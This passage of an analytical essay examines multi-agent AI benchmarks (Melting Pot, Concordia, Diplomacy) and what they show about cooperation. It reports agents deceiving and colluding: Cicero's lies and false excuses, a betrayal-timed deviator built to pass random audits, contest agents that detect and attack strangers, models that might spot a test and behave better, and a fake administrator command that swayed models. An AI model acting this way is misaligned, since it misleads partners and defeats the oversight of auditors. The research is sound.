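In the symmetric problem, the coin toss gives each player 2.5 on average, and any impartial standard would recommend it. In the asymmetric one, the answer depends on the welfare function, which is a rule for scoring how good an outcome is for the group. A utilitarian function adds up the payoffs, an egalitarian one looks at the smaller payoff, and the Nash function multiplies them:

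| Outcome | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Coin toss, (3, 1.5) on average | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Suppose one company builds its agent to maximise the total payoff, and another builds its agent to maximise the smaller payoff. The first agent insists on (4, 1) and the second insists on (2, 2), so both get 0, the worst result by either agent's standard. Neither agent is selfish, because each would favour the same outcome if the players swapped roles. Both try to cooperate, but they fail because they have different standards for what counts as cooperation.

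Welfare functions can at least rule out some demands. If the choice were between (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player would prefer (1, 11), but no impartial welfare function would rank it higher.

Stastny and colleagues tested LOLA and a form of tit-for-tat that works in longer games. The tit-for-tat agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes, and it switches to punishing when it detects defection. Agents from separate training runs typically cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. The researchers then tried a repeated version of the (4, 1) or (2, 2) game and a modified Coin Game. In the modified game, the agents must collect one coin together, though it benefits one of them more, and only one agent can take the other coin.

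In these two bargaining games, performance dropped slightly when separately trained agents had the same welfare function, and sharply when they had different ones. An outcome got full marks if it was the best by any of the welfare functions tested, so the scoring can't explain the failures. In the modified Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for defection and punished it. Retaliation, which protects an agent from exploitation, can therefore also cause conflict between agents that only disagree about what is fair.

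### Flexible agents and stubborn ones

The researchers' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their agent has a list of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seems to be following a different function from the list, the agent picks again at random, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions on its list. In the (4, 1) or (2, 2) game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no function in common.

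But an agent that accepts either outcome will end up with whichever one a stubborn partner demands. Suppose each company can make its agent flexible or stubborn, and two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either outcome. Ignoring the rounds they lose while settling, the companies face these payoffs:

| | Second agent flexible | Second agent insists on (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
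| **First agent insists on (4, 1)** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The companies face the same incentives as players in a game of Chicken. Each wants a stubborn agent if the other's is flexible, and a flexible one if the other's is stubborn. Norm-adaptive policies therefore move the bargaining problem to the companies' choice of design, where people may at least be able to discuss it.

The experiments leave out some things that could make bargaining easier for advanced AI. Language models can discuss principles before they act, and Stastny and colleagues suggest building agents that do this. If most agents run on a few underlying models, they may also have similar ideas of fairness. On the other hand, the experiments assume that each agent knows the other's true payoffs. In a real negotiation, the agent that gets 1 from the outcome (4, 1) could pretend to get nothing, which would lower the apparent total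 from 5 to 4 and remove the utilitarian case for that outcome.

The objection is strongest against the simplest dilemmas. But in Clean-up, every agent would rather someone else cleaned the river, so the game arguably already contains a bargaining problem over who does the cleaning. Researchers can easily miss this problem if they measure only the group's total reward, which doesn't show who did the cleaning, or if they give every agent the same dislike of inequality, which settles the dispute in advance.

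### Crawlers and cartels

Piche and colleagues mention a real case that looks much like Commons Harvest. Companies' web crawlers, competing to download training data, sent so much traffic to small code-hosting sites that some of them went down. The six questions show how far the resemblance goes:

| Question | Sequential social dilemmas | Companies' crawlers on a small site |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goals are shared or opposed? | Each agent has its own reward, and all gain from restraint | Each company wants the data, and all lose if the site goes down |
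| Who trained the agents? | Usually one team, though each agent learns from its own reward | Separate companies |
| How open-ended are actions and messages? | Usually eight to ten moves and no messages | Mostly page requests, but more capable agents could also write messages and code |
| Can the agents harm outsiders? | No, everyone affected is a player | Yes, the site's owner and its other visitors |
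| What do the agents already know? | Only what they learn from the game | For language-model agents, much of what people have written, including about social dilemmas |
| Can the agents make binding commitments? | No, though they can learn to retaliate | Perhaps, through contracts or limits that the site enforces |

Sequential social dilemmas show how competent agents can ruin something they all depend on without any of them intending harm, even if each does exactly what its owner asked. The finding that ordinary training produces greedy behavior in small networks has also held for language models, at least in two-player games. This is stronger evidence that results transfer than Hanabi or StarCraft can provide, though Piche and colleagues had to describe the prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels because the game was probably in the models' training data.

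The absence of outsiders from these games matters most for the remedies, because a method that counts as a remedy in the games could be a way to collude in a market. Petrol stations that compete on price are in a social dilemma with one another. Tit-for-tat would solve it for them at drivers' expense, much as the German stations' price matching seems to have done.

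## Does Melting Pot show how AI agents will treat strangers?

Researchers usually test agents in a sequential social dilemma with the same partners they trained with. Outside the laboratory, an AI agent will often have to deal with agents that somebody else built, and it may treat them differently from the agents it trained with. Melting Pot tests agents with strangers in Clean-up, Commons Harvest and many similar games.

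### How the test works

Leibo and colleagues, who introduced Melting Pot in 2021, give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, and the answer could change overnight if a competitor recalled its own cars. So it needs cars that can cope with unfamiliar vehicles and with each other. The test works as follows:

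1. Researchers train their agents in one of the substrates, by any method they like.
2. The benchmark's designers have separately trained the background population of strangers, whose members each behave in a particular way.
3. A scenario puts some of the researchers' agents, called the focal population, into the substrate with some of the background agents. The focal agents can react to what they see, but their training is over.
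4. The score is the average return of the $m$ focal agents, leaving out the background agents:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{focal}} J_i$$

Focal agents outnumber the strangers in "resident" scenarios and are outnumbered by them in "visitor" scenarios. In a third kind of scenario there are no strangers, and every player is a copy of one focal agent. This reveals agents that do well only because others do a different job. In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, one group averaged 237.9 with its usual partners but 1.5 when every player was a copy of the same member.

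The designers train most background agents by rewarding them for specific events, such as cleaning the river. This is much less work than building a new game, so they could make more than 80 scenarios from 21 substrates. But the resulting strangers have fixed policies and may lack the qualities they seem to have. In one version of Commons Harvest, two agents have to guard the two entrances of a room and trust each other not to take too many apples. The designers didn't know how to train agents that trust each other, so they penalised the background agents for crossing an invisible line dividing the room in half. Each one then guarded its own entrance and ate only from its own half, much as a trustworthy partner would.

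### Exploiting strangers can raise the score

Melting Pot includes a version of the prisoner's dilemma for eight players. They walk around collecting items that commit them to cooperating or defecting, and then confront one another. As in the earlier table, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

In one scenario, six focal agents play with two strangers who nearly always cooperate. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the strangers always cooperate and every pair meets exactly once. The focal agents could follow one of three policies:

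| Focal agents' policy | Average focal return (the score) | Average stranger's return |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 7 × 3 = 21 | 21 |
| Defect against everyone | 5 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 13 | 3 |
| Cooperate with one another, defect against strangers | 5 × 3 + 2 × 4 = **23** | 3 |

The last policy gets the best score. Compared with cooperating with everyone, it gives each focal agent 2 more points and each stranger 18 fewer, so the total for all eight players falls from 168 to 144. Leibo and colleagues write that focal agents will do well in this scenario by defecting against the strangers, as long as they can tell who the strangers are.

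The 2021 experiments compared selfish agents, which learned from their own reward, with "prosocial" ones, which learned from the group's average reward. When a single focal agent visited seven cooperators, the selfish version of a standard method called A3C scored 30.9 and the prosocial version scored 5.7. The gap is large partly because the player with the lower payoff has to leave the game for a while, so a successful defector can immediately exploit someone else. But when the same agents played the same game with six focal agents and two cooperators, the prosocial version scored higher, by 13.7 to 10.7, so which version looks better depends on how many strangers there are.

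Leibo and colleagues also suggest measuring the background agents' average return to indicate how the trained agents might affect people. In the scenarios they checked, the background agents generally did better with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. So Melting Pot can show harm to strangers, but only if researchers report the background agents' return. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) explain in *Melting Pot 2.0* that the combined return of all players could not be the main score because it is always zero in a zero-sum game. That is a good reason not to use it for the whole suite, but researchers could still report both the trained agents' return and the background agents' return for the mixed-motive games.

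### Sharing rewards helped on one map and hurt on another

Commons Harvest has an open map, where anyone can reach any apple, and a closed one, where the apples are in rooms that a single agent can defend. Sixteen agents play at once. The table gives average focal returns for V-MPO, the method with the best overall results in 2021. The strangers here are quick to fire the beam that removes other players.

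| Map and partners | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Open, training partners only | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Open, 14 focal agents and 2 strangers | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Open, 10 focal agents and 6 strangers | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Closed, training partners only | 99.4 | 26.1 |
| Closed, 14 focal agents and 2 strangers | 96.8 | 26.0 |
| Closed, 10 focal agents and 6 strangers | 91.4 | 16.3 |
| Closed, 4 focal agents and 12 strangers | 81.2 | 4.7 |

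When playing with their training partners, agents that shared rewards collected four times as much as selfish ones on the open map, but only about a quarter as much on the closed map. These figures come from a single training run for each method on each map, so small differences mean little. But the other two methods that Leibo and colleagues tested also did better with shared rewards on the open map and worse on the closed one.

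On the open map, an agent that leaves the last apple in a patch will probably lose it to another agent. Selfish agents therefore strip the patches, and they got less than agents that moved at random, which averaged 30.0. Sharing rewards removes the reason to race for the apples. On the closed map, an agent that controls a room can be fairly sure of keeping what grows there, so even a selfish agent has a reason to leave some apples to regrow.

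Sharing rewards also makes learning harder. If sixteen agents share everything equally, each gets a sixteenth of a point for every apple, whichever agent picks it. Each agent then has difficulty learning which of its own actions helped, and it can earn a decent reward while doing nothing. Leibo and colleagues give both problems as general reasons why prosocial agents did worse overall, and both probably contributed to the result on the closed map.

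The table also shows how much the benefit of sharing rewards depends on the other players. On the open map, the prosocial agents' return fell from 65.7 to 13.4 when six of the sixteen players were strangers. They had learned restraint only among other restrained agents, so they had no practice dealing with unrestrained ones. The unconditional cooperators in Trust-and-Split had the same weakness. In Clean-up, the benefit was more robust to strangers. Selfish agents earned nothing with their training partners because nobody cleaned the river. With one stranger who cleaned only if somebody else did, prosocial V-MPO agents averaged 250.5 and selfish ones 65.8.

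Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation. That is sensible advice for scoring well, but a designer who cares about the strangers might want a different balance. A low score can mean that an agent was helpless against aggressive strangers, which is clearly a fault, or that it declined to exploit friendly ones, which may not be.

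### What Melting Pot 2.0 added

Agapiou and colleagues expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added full support for games in which players have different roles. In one berry-growing game, half the players prefer red berries and half prefer green ones. Berries ripen fastest if everyone plants the same colour, so the players face a bargaining problem over which colour to plant. In one scenario, four focal agents who prefer red join twelve strangers who plant green, and the focal agents do best by planting green too.

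The new experiments used three training runs instead of one. Prosocial agents again did worse overall but better in Clean-up and on the open map of Commons Harvest. But A3C, now renamed ACB, went from last to first among the learning methods. Agapiou and colleagues think this was mainly because they had given it a component that adjusts for the size of rewards, which V-MPO already had in 2021. As with the entropy setting in Hanabi, a detail of training changed which method looked best.

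They also warn that their normalised scores can be misleading. The scores usually run from 0 for an agent that moves at random to 1 for an agent trained on the test scenario. In the Coin Game, random agents lost so many points that every trained agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. In some cooking scenarios, the random agent did better than any trained one because it stayed out of the way of competent strangers.

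Researchers can use Melting Pot without having agents meet strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, reports results on four Melting Pot games but leaves out the scenarios with unfamiliar agents, because the paper is about how a team cooperates.

### A contest entry with a secret handshake

Twenty-three teams entered a 2023 contest based on four of the substrates. They could practise on 22 scenarios, and the organisers then tested their agents on 51 new ones. The new scenarios varied the number of strangers or the mixture of behaviours in the practice ones. Agents couldn't send messages.

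The winner used hand-written rules tailored to each game, with no learning. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the leading entries, including a hand-written one from a team called Marlshmallows. In a game about claiming territory, its agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. They treat any neighbour that doesn't perform the sequence as a stranger, and later try to get strangers within range and shoot them. In Clean-up, the agents line up against the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others pick apples.

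Another leading team, rookie, trained neural networks but had much the same aim. In the berry game, its agents were supposed to recognise one another by turning blue, an unpopular colour. The agents did badly because the team mixed up the codes for red and blue and discovered this only on the last day. In the prisoner's dilemma, the team wanted its agents to cooperate with one another, but to cooperate only weakly with strangers or defect against them. This is close to the best policy in the small example above.

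The contest's organisers also found that some agents had learned to coordinate within their own group in ways that hurt others. This is collusion in the risk catalogue's terms, and Hanabi and StarCraft combat can't show it. But the main contest score counted this behaviour as success whenever it raised the focal agents' return. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped to run the contest, defines cooperative intelligence in *Cooperative AI Contest*, a page about a later competition, as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. The focal return measures only whether the agent achieved its goals.

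### Were the high-scoring entries cooperative?

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest to find out what the entries were good at. The organisers had labelled each of the 51 scenarios with up to 16 demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Some labels always occurred together, so the researchers removed the duplicates. Of the remaining demands, they kept only the seven associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder.

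The researchers then estimated an ability profile for each entry. It contains an ability $\theta_j$ for each demand $j$, between 0 and 1, and a base chance $\rho$, which describes how well the entry does when a demand is absent. The expected score in scenario $i$ is the product of seven numbers:

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if scenario } i \text{ has demand } j \\ \rho & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

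Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.5. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, its expected score is $0.95^7 \approx 0.70$. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, the expected score falls to $0.95^6 \times 0.5 \approx 0.37$. Because the analysis multiplies these numbers, a high forgiveness ability can't make up for a low reciprocity ability. The analysis estimates each entry's abilities by finding the values that best explain its actual scores.

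To test the profiles, Tešić and colleagues fitted them to 80% of the data and predicted the rest. For most entries, the predictions were better than guessing the entry's average score. They were poor for several entries, and the researchers interpreted only the profiles that explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. The researchers seem to have divided the data by blocks of five episodes, with up to 16 blocks from each scenario. If so, the test mostly shows that the profiles can predict more episodes of the scenarios they were fitted to, which is easier than predicting behaviour in a new scenario.

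The high-scoring entries stood out mainly for their high base chance, meaning they did especially well when there were no cooperative demands. Some lower-scoring entries had clearly higher estimated abilities for reciprocity and convention following than some of the leaders. Estimates for teaching, forgiveness and working under time pressure hardly differed between entries. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't help.

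This is good evidence against treating the contest ranking as a ranking of cooperativeness. It is weaker evidence about which entries were cooperative, because some demands appeared in few scenarios and the analysis didn't account for which game each score came from. The abilities also come from the same focal returns as the ranking, so an entry that scores well in scenarios labelled "reciprocity" gets a high reciprocity ability even if it got those scores by exploiting the strangers. Detecting that would require looking at the strangers' returns or watching the games.

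### Strangers who can talk

Concordia is a software framework that uses language models to run text worlds similar to tabletop role-playing games. An agent describes in words what it wants to do, and a "game master" decides what happens. In 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation and several partners used it to apply Melting Pot's protocol to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, December 2025) reports the results.

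There were five substrates:

- Friends choose which pub to go to, and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- Merchants haggle over fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages.
- The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show discuss and play a series of small social dilemmas.

As in Melting Pot, the agents under test met unfamiliar characters, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as visitors. All entries used the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so richer teams could not win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote only the code around the model, such as the code that managed its memory and prompts.

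To try to deal with exploitation, Smith and colleagues also designed most of the scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains it shared with others. This works because they decided in advance which behaviour in each story counts as cooperative. In the strike, for example, the workers cooperate by stopping work together, although their boss then has to pay them more. As in the petrol case, defining cooperation also involves choosing whose losses to overlook.

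The 25 teams' agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline the organisers called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline most in persuasion. The same ability that helps bring reluctant workers into a strike would also help an agent talk a stranger into a bad deal.

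These results are weak evidence of how well current models cooperate. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and Smith and colleagues report that agents got distracted, lost track of their goals and sometimes produced no meaningful output. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios than in the 14 held-out ones, which could mean that the teams had tuned the agents too closely to the practice set. The more useful result is that the protocol works with language models, so researchers could run it on newer ones and also record what happens to the strangers.

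### What the strangers leave out

The last column of the table describes agents from many companies that meet while shopping, booking or negotiating for their users.

| Question | Melting Pot | Concordia contest | AI agents meeting online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goals are shared or opposed? | All types of game, mostly mixed-motive | Mixed motives, usually with gains to share | Mixed motives, and agents may not know each other's goals |
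| Who trained the agents? | Researchers train the focal agents and the benchmark's designers train the strangers | Separate teams wrote the code around one shared model | Many companies, perhaps using a few underlying models |
| How open-ended are actions and messages? | Movement and a few special actions, no messages | Free text, within a story | Free text, computer code and tools |
| Can the agents harm outsiders? | They can harm background agents, whom the main score ignores | Only characters in the story | Yes |
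| What do the agents already know? | The game world, but not the strangers | Much of what people have written | Much of what people have written, and perhaps that they are being tested |
| Can the agents make binding commitments? | No, though some strangers retaliate | They can make promises and break them | Perhaps, through contracts or software |

Melting Pot is closer to this situation than Hanabi or StarCraft combat because it combines unfamiliar partners with mixed motives. It can show an agent being exploited, exploiting others or adapting to a local custom. But its agents can't invent new kinds of action, and its games include no one like the drivers in the petrol case, who are affected without playing. Background agents can partly stand in for such people if researchers report the background agents' returns.

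In the standard protocol, a focal agent meets strangers only in the test, so a stranger's presence reveals that the agent is being tested. An agent that learned only from the game's reward can't exploit this, because it was never rewarded for treating strangers differently. But the Marlshmallows team exploited it by writing rules for its agents that detect strangers and attack them. A language model might be able to work out for itself that it is in a test, and then treat strangers better than it would elsewhere. Including varied strangers in training would make their presence weaker evidence of a test. Team rookie added scripted players to its training games for a different reason, to give its agents some competition, and found that this improved their performance.

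## Does Diplomacy resemble negotiation and deception between AI systems?

Diplomacy is the only one of the five benchmarks in which players normally negotiate in ordinary language. They negotiate in private, and the rules don't require them to keep their word.

### Why alliances form and break

Each player commands armies and fleets, and can keep about as many units as they have supply centres. All units are equally strong, so one unit can't push another out of a province by itself. But a second unit, which may belong to another player, can support the attack. Two players working together can therefore beat a third acting alone, and much of the negotiation is about who will support whom.

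Two allies in Diplomacy can't both win outright, because a win requires 18 of the 34 supply centres. Early in the game, allies can grow by taking centres that nobody owns. Once those are gone, a player can only gain centres that other players lose.

Betrayal is tempting because orders are secret. Suppose Austria and Italy agree to attack Turkey, and Austria sends its armies east because Italy has promised not to cross their border. All players reveal their orders simultaneously, so Austria discovers a broken promise only when Italian armies arrive. By then it may have lost centres, and therefore units, that it would need to retaliate. But if a player betrays others too often, they will soon refuse to support its attacks.

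### How Cicero planned and talked

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which Meta built to play the full game against people. Training by self-play alone would not have been enough. An earlier self-play agent was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people because it didn't behave as human allies expected. Hanabi researchers had the same problem with self-play.

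Cicero therefore combined a planner with a fairly small language model, both of which learned from human games. The language model trained on 40,408 games containing almost 13 million messages. In each round of negotiation, Cicero worked as follows:

1. It predicted every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far.
2. The planner looked for the orders that would serve Cicero best against those predictions, while staying close to how people play.
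3. The planner passed an "intent" to the language model. This was a list of the orders Cicero planned to give and the orders it hoped its partner would give, chosen from those the partner might plausibly accept.
4. The language model wrote several possible messages to match the intent.
5. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero repeated the planning whenever it sent or received a message, and its last plan became its orders.

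For step 4, the language model had to learn which messages go with which orders. Human players often lie, so their orders were a poor guide to what their messages meant. Bakhtin and colleagues used a lie detector to select games in which players seemed truthful, and trained a second model on these games to infer the orders that a message implied. They then labelled all the training messages with the orders this model inferred. Raters judged 93% of the dialogue model's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a version without intents or information about the board.

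Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

### Meta's claim that Cicero was honest

According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, Cicero developer Mike Lewis wrote that the system was designed to "never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changed its mind. The research paper called Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful".

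Park and colleagues later searched the game records for a survey of AI deception and found what they considered plain lies. The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* discusses several of their examples. In one, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to attack England in the North Sea. It then promised England to defend the North Sea against any invader, and told Germany that England believed this. In another, Cicero had been offline and explained its absence to a human player by mentioning a girlfriend.

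Cicero remade its plan after every message, so it is barely possible that each message to England and Germany matched its plan at the time. Park and colleagues reply that Cicero made its promise to England only after arranging the attack with Germany. The essay calls the idea that Cicero changed its mind absurd, and argues that what matters is whether Cicero's words and actions together mislead another player.

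Cicero's design suggests a simpler explanation for both examples. Meta's engineers had made Cicero's messages fit its intents, which are lists of planned orders. A promise to defend England *if* somebody attacks is not an order, and the message about a girlfriend had nothing to do with orders. Consistency with planned moves is a much narrower property than honesty, and many false statements could satisfy it.

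Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes another way around it in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. When Cicero planned to betray a player, its language model wrote messages that were honest about the plan. The filter for strategic value rejected all of them because they would have warned the victim, so Cicero said nothing. In the next round, it would often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time. Human players often write this after a silence, so Cicero had probably learned it from them. The victims often accepted the excuse and kept working with Cicero. The components together deceived players even though each did roughly what its designers wanted.

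Agents can also mislead without words. Meta's Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy that forbids messages. Zijlstra recalls a game in which it moved into his territory, then reassured him by repeatedly supporting his units for no tactical reason. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little open, Diplodocus attacked at once. A company that monitors only the messages between its agents would miss this kind of deception.

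### Did Cicero win by talking?

A system can win a negotiation game without being a good negotiator. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games in which two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them. Before each round of talks, the people recorded their planned moves so the researchers could see whether a conversation changed their minds. Players also marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they believed were lies.

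| | Cicero to people | People to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

People were about twice as persuasive as Cicero and broke commitments about twice as often. But players, who had been told that a computer was playing, suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected each other. They were very poor at spotting lies, and correctly identified only five in the 2,276 messages between people.

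Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play one another in 180 games, with three copies able to send messages and four silent. Some of the talking copies could send only messages about moves, while others sent random messages from old games. Those that sent messages about moves finished with 0.2 more supply centres than those that sent random messages, a difference within the margin of error. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Good planning therefore seems to explain most of Cicero's success, although copies of Cicero may react to messages differently from people.

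These results make Cicero look less manipulative than the examples from Park and colleagues suggest, but they don't contradict those examples. The researchers detected broken commitments with a program that checked only for specific moves a player had promised and not made, so it would miss a false excuse, a tactical silence or a broken promise of alliance. Only about half of the cases it flagged were real, so the percentages are also rough.

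### What happens to agents that break agreements

Cicero's conversations are hard to score because people can make promises in many ways. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by replacing conversation with formal contracts, which limit what each of two agents may do in the next turn. One set of rules allowed agents to agree only not to attack each other, while the other allowed them to agree on exactly what each of their units would do.

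At first, the agents had no way to break a contract. The researchers then introduced "deviators", which sign contracts but break them whenever another move looks better. Some of the honest agents could retaliate. Such an agent, called a sanctioning agent, behaves normally until another agent $j$ breaks a contract with it. For the rest of the game it then chooses moves that maximise

$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

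where $V_i$ is its own chance of winning, $V_j$ is the deviator's chance, and $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 1, is the weight it puts on revenge. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 25%, while another gives them 17% and 10%. The first scores −5 and the second scores 7, so the agent gives up three percentage points of its own chance to hurt the deviator.

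| Agents | Opponents | How often the agents won |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators with binding contracts | Agents that can't communicate | Up to 2.5 times as often as their opponents |
| Deviators | Negotiators that never retaliate | Two to three times as often |
| Deviators | A majority of sanctioning agents | Much less often |
| One deviator with optimised timing | Six sanctioning agents | 1.0% to 1.7% more often |

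The deviator in the last row is the most worrying. Kramár and colleagues let it wait until betrayal would bring a large gain and its victims would be too weak to respond, and they tuned the thresholds for both conditions so that it won as often as possible. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts. When it broke a non-aggression contract, it did so on average at turn 82 of a game that lasted 101 turns.

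An agent like this would look trustworthy in almost any routine check. If an auditor picked 100 contracts at random from an agent that keeps 99.8% of them, the chance of finding no breach would be

$$0.998^{100} \approx 0.82$$

An auditor who looked only at the early part of each game would probably find no broken promises. A high rate of kept promises is therefore poor evidence of what an agent will do when the stakes are high and nobody can punish it.

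The agent did not come up with this strategy by itself, since the researchers specified which two things it should watch for. Punishment is also not a complete solution, because it puts the agent that punishes at a disadvantage. Kramár and colleagues found that agents that keep learning may stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. They suggest reputations that last from one game to the next as a further deterrent.

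### General language models play the full game

Until recently, an AI system needed special training to play Diplomacy well. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes the board in text and lists the legal moves, so almost any language model can play. In the main test, each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small model, with three rounds of negotiation per turn.

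The score combines how long a model survives, how many centres it holds and whether it wins early. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 41.2, just ahead of Kimi K2 with 40.6. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, came last with 29.4. Survival to the end seems to count for 25 of these points, so the differences in play were larger than they look. All of these models are now old.

Duffy and colleagues also used GPT-4o to find promises in the messages of four models and check them against the orders that followed. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise:

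| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

The researchers think the pattern reflects an emerging understanding of strategy, because the models broke the promises that would restrict them most. But incompetence could explain much of it just as well. A model can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but it has to write a correct order to keep a promise of support. Models in the main test gave invalid orders 6% to 14% of the time, and support orders were especially error-prone. The checking process counted a failure to act as a broken promise, whatever the reason. Repeated checks by GPT-4o agreed with one another only moderately. To separate lies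 from mistakes, researchers would need to compare each promise with the model's plans at the time.

In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey which method of persuasion to use. Lies won over another country 11% of the time, and both lies and apologies did clearly better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator, ordering the recipient to obey, worked 31% of the time. But the targets were all copies of one small model, and the persuaders lied because the researchers told them to. The experiment is evidence that some models are easy to deceive, but it provides little evidence of how often models would choose to lie.

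Prompts strongly affected how the models played. Devstral, a small model, won three out of ten games as France with the basic prompt, and nine out of ten with a prompt that said holding a position never wins and called its units "conquistadors". A model's apparent aggression in such a game may therefore come largely from its instructions.

### A version in which peace pays

Diplomacy has a fixed number of supply centres, so no treaty can make everyone better off in the end. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* points out that real diplomacy is different because two countries that agree not to go to war can both gain. Most deals that AI agents might negotiate for companies or their customers can also benefit both sides.

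*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changes the scoring to reward peace. Suppose, for example, that each year a country earns one point for every supply centre it holds beyond the number of units it keeps. Two neighbours that each have five centres and five units earn nothing. If both disband four units, each earns four points a year for as long as the peace lasts. But if only one disarms, the other can take its centres, so each has to trust the other to disarm.

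This turns the game into a social dilemma in which players can negotiate but may disagree about who should disarm first or how far. *Welfare Diplomacy* analyses both mutual disarmament and the bargaining problems that remain. In its experiments with language models, including GPT-4, more communication was associated with higher welfare. *Welfare Diplomacy* also includes games in which one or two countries set out to exploit the rest. This test matters because peaceful agents could be as easy to exploit as the unconditional cooperators in Trust-and-Split.

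The new scoring makes betrayal less necessary, so a lie in this version would be more informative than one in the original. If a model still deceives its neighbours when honest cooperation would serve it well, the game's incentives are a weaker explanation for the deception.

### How close is the match?

The right-hand column describes agents that negotiate contracts for different companies.

| Question | Standard Diplomacy | Companies' negotiating agents |
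|---|---|---|
| Whose goals are shared or opposed? | All players are rivals, but some can gain together at others' expense | Usually both sides can gain, though they disagree about the terms |
| Who trained the agents? | One team for Cicero, several companies when language models play | Separate companies, perhaps using a few underlying models |
| How open-ended are actions and messages? | Free text, but only legal orders | Free text, computer code and tools |
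| Can the agents harm outsiders? | No, everyone affected is a player | Yes |
| What do the agents already know? | For language models, much of what people have written, including that Diplomacy players lie | Much of what people have written, and perhaps that they are being tested |
| Can the agents make binding commitments? | No, except in experiments that add contracts | Often, through contracts or software |

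Diplomacy resembles interactions between advanced AI systems more closely than the other four benchmarks do in language, private information and commitment. An agent has to decide whom to believe, and it can tell different partners incompatible stories. France and Germany's plot against England is also a small case of collusion. However, England was a player and could fight back, unlike the real drivers in Germany who paid more for petrol.

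Diplomacy's resemblance to negotiation between AI systems varies most with whether deals can be enforced. The game resembles a negotiation between agents that have no court or shared software to hold them to a deal. Companies usually have contracts, so their agents may have less reason to break promises and more reason to mislead each other before signing.

### What a lie in a game shows

People who play Diplomacy agree to be lied to, so we wouldn't call a player dishonest for lying, just as we wouldn't for bluffing at poker. A language model trained on text about Diplomacy may likewise treat lying as part of the game, and might still be honest when it negotiates a lease. How often a model lies in Diplomacy is therefore weak evidence of how often it would lie elsewhere.

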